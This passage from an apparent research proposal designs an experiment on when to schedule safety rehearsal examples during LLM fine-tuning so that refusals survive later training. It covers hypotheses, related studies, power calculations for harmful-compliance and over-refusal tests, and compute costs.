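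| 7 | Triggered rehearsal reaches the same safety with a smaller dose | The triggered schedule uses far fewer than 500 examples and ends within 3 points of even blocks | It needs the full dose, or even blocks with the same smaller dose do as well | Rehearsal triggered by measured forgetting |

These hypotheses can't all be true. If timing makes no difference, the hypotheses favoring spread rehearsal, widening gaps and a final block are false. But a final block could work best for a model that won't be trained again, and spread rehearsal for one that will.

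### Earlier versions of these ideas

Sam and colleagues write that earlier work on safety data in pretraining always introduced the data at the start, implicitly assuming that timing doesn't matter. Atreya and colleagues argue that timing does matter for general knowledge. They attribute their method's better retention to scheduling rather than the amount of exposure, but the method may have replayed a different amount of old text than uniform replay did.

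The hypothesis about widening gaps comes from Feng, Wang and colleagues, who developed the model-time clock. They say that frequent early replay matters because updates are large then, and that replay can become rarer as learning stabilizes. If they are right, widening gaps should lose their advantage when updates stay the same size throughout training.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) give the closest published statement of the hypotheses about frozen and retrained models in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained it on text about music, and then fine-tuned it on text about chemistry. They varied how they split the music text between pretraining and the separate music stage, using 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of it in total. The model saw each music text exactly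 once.

Saving all the music text for the separate stage gave the lowest loss on music right after that stage. Moving more of it into pretraining raised that loss but lowered the loss on music after the chemistry training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes. In another experiment, they trained every model on music until it stopped improving. The models then had nearly the same loss on music, whatever they had seen in pretraining, but they forgot different amounts during the chemistry stage, so a test before that stage would not have shown the difference.

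This indirectly supports the idea that the best schedule depends on what happens to the model next. The experiment measured loss on music, not refusals, and it spread the data over two stages of very different length instead of over one short run. Sam and colleagues give a similar reason to doubt late placement of safety data, which is that late interventions may be superficial and easy for later fine-tuning to remove. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, however, found that safety text at the end of pretraining protected refusals through later training better than the same text placed earlier. They compared only two positions and did not test spreading the text out.

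Guo, Wu and Yiu proposed triggered safety rehearsal in SafeAnchor, but always combined it with other protections. The other two hypotheses come from research on human learning, one from work on spacing and the other from work on interleaving. The hypothesis about look-alikes is the least likely to hold, because putting each pair in one batch made no visible difference in the small calculation in the section on interleaving.

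### One experiment for all seven

Llama-3-8B suits this test because it already refuses most harmful requests before fine-tuning, whereas rehearsal would mostly teach Mistral-7B new refusals. The 500 safety examples would be 250 harmful requests with refusals and 250 harmless requests that resemble them, with helpful answers. Every safety batch would hold five matched pairs to keep the mix the same throughout the run. To preserve that mix, the shuffled schedule would keep the 50 safety batches whole and place them at random among the task batches. The model should learn from the supplied answers rather than by matching the original model's scores, because matching has no effect when all the safety batches come at the start.

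Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three harmless tasks form six ordered pairs. The tests would run once after the model learns the first task of a pair with rehearsal, and again after it learns the second task without safety examples. A control model would learn the same tasks with no rehearsal.

Each schedule needs two versions. In one, the learning rate on task steps falls linearly from its full value to zero, and in the other it stays at half that value. Both versions add up to about 250 full-rate task steps, so they differ mainly in whether the early updates are larger. The safety steps use half the full rate in both versions and under every schedule, so their learning rate doesn't confound the comparison. Recording how far the weights move would show any remaining imbalance caused by AdamW.

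The "even", "widening" and "last" schedules all end with safety steps, so the gap between the last rehearsal and the test is the same for all three, both at the end of the run and after the second task. The "first" schedule can't match this gap, because 500 task steps always follow its only safety block.

Four additional comparisons deal with what the main schedules leave unclear:

- To separate spacing from recency, one model gets ten safety steps after every 40 task steps until step 250. Another gets 200 task steps and then 50 safety steps in a row. Both then train on the task for 300 more steps. If even blocks beat the "first" schedule but spreading has no advantage here, the early block lost because it came early, and massing was not the problem.
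- To test the effect of look-alikes, a second version of the even schedule uses the same examples but puts the two halves of each pair in different batches. Every batch still has five harmful and five harmless requests.
- For every triggered run, another run uses the same number of safety examples in even blocks. If it does as well, a smaller dose was enough and the trigger added nothing.
- To find out what happens under an ordinary recipe, two more sets of runs let the learning rate fall on every step. One mixes safety examples into the task batches at random and the other puts them all at the end.

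The tests would measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and performance on both tasks. Task performance matters most after the second fine-tune, because a model that barely learned the new task will also have forgotten little. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues addressed this by repeating the last stage at several learning rates and comparing how much old ability each model kept for a given level of new learning. Researchers could do the same here with two or three rates. Reporting how much refusal each model lost between the two tests, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did, would also help, since a model can finish with more refusals than another only because it started with more.

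If the two hypotheses about final blocks and spread rehearsal both hold, combining the two schedules may suit developers who don't know whether anyone will train their model further. Testing every possible order would take too much compute. Kotha and Liang faced this problem with pretraining data and reduced it to two numbers, the share of the target data saved for the final stage and the share of old data replayed in that stage. A follow-up experiment could vary how many of the 500 safety examples go into the final block (125, 250 or 375) and spread the rest evenly.

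### How many test prompts

For a model that carries out 5% of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's 240 harmful requests, the standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 240) = 0.014

or 1.4 points. A single comparison of two models with true rates of 5% and 8% would then detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. The usual goal is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of prompts needed for each model is

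n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.08, this is 7.85 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,050 requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's four sets of harmful requests contain 1,180 in total, which is just enough, but near-duplicates would reduce the effective number.

The formula assumes that each model gets different prompts. Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because only the requests on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose both models carry out the same 3% of requests, and one carries out a further 2% while the other carries out a different 5%. Their rates are still 5% and 8%, but about 600 prompts are enough.

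Very low rates of harmful compliance are a bigger problem, because distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 separate prompts per model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's rehearsal with supplied answers left Llama at 1.2%. Their models saw each safety example nine times, so one pass may leave more room for the schedules to differ. A few trial runs with the shuffled schedule would show whether it does. If harmful compliance falls below about 3% in those runs, the experimenter should reduce the dose for every schedule before starting the experiment.

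Testing seven hypotheses also increases the risk of false positives. If each of seven independent tests has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 30%. Reducing the risk in each test to 0.7% brings the total back to about 5%, but requires nearly 1,700 prompts instead of 1,050. At a minimum, the experimenter should choose one main comparison for each hypothesis in advance.

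The hypothesis that timing makes no difference needs a different kind of test, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The results support it only if the whole range of plausible differences lies within 3 percentage points of zero. If two schedules both have a true rate of 5%, showing this takes about 900 separate prompts per model.

### How many training runs

Testing one trained model on many prompts gives a precise result for that model, but another training run with a different random seed may produce a different model. The standard deviation of only 0.1 points that Atreya and colleagues report for uniform replay's arithmetic score comes from repeated tests of the same model, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

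Published results roughly show how much runs vary. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models with three seeds for one task order, and the standard deviation of harmful compliance ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points, depending on the model and method. Llama with score matching is closest to the 5% assumed above, averaging 4.2% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Fraser and colleagues trained five small Llama models without safety examples, and the 9-point range in their most extreme case suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points.

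Variation between runs adds 2s²/k to the squared standard error of the difference, where s is the standard deviation between runs in percentage points and k is the number of runs per schedule. The table combines this term with the error from 1,180 shared prompts, using the overlap between models assumed above.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per schedule to detect 3 points | Smallest difference that three runs would detect |
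|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 1 point | 4 | 3.1 points |
| 2 points | 15 | 5.1 points |
| 2.5 points | 23 | 6.1 points |
| 4 points | 58 | 9.4 points |

Three runs per condition is common in this field, and both Fang and colleagues and Feng, Wang and colleagues used three. That is enough to show that rehearsal works, because rehearsal can lower harmful compliance by tens of points, but it is probably too few to compare schedules. The figures in the table are approximate. A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain, and the true value could be several times larger. But the published standard deviations already include some of the noise from individual prompts, which the calculation counts a second time.

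Task order also adds variation, but much less with rehearsal. Over the same three orders, the standard deviation of Llama's harmful compliance was 16.8 points after task training alone and 0.4 points with rehearsal on supplied answers. Running every schedule on the same tasks with the same seeds removes the part of this variation that affects all schedules equally.

Over-refusal is harder to measure. On Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's hard set of 500 harmless requests, models trained with rehearsal had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points between seeds. Assuming 15 runs per condition, a standard deviation of 4 points and two models that differ on a fifth of the requests, the experiment could detect a change of about 7 points or more. For comparison, changing the safety examples from 70% harmful requests to 50% lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points. If pairing requests with their look-alikes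 has a much smaller effect, this experiment would miss it.

Five seeds for each of the three first tasks give 15 runs per condition, enough to detect a difference in harmful compliance of about 3.1 points with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The six schedules and the control, each at two learning-rate settings, make 14 conditions. The additional comparisons add six more, for a total of 300 first-stage runs. Training the models from the main 14 conditions on both remaining tasks adds 420 shorter runs.

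At the speeds that Guo, Wu and Yiu report for a 7-billion-parameter model on two A100 processors, the training would take about 540 hours and the safety tests about 560, or six and a half weeks in total. Generating test responses in batches could shorten the tests considerably. A team with less time could start by testing whether the better schedule depends on further training, using only the even and last schedules at a constant learning rate. This would need 30 first-stage runs and 60 second-stage runs.
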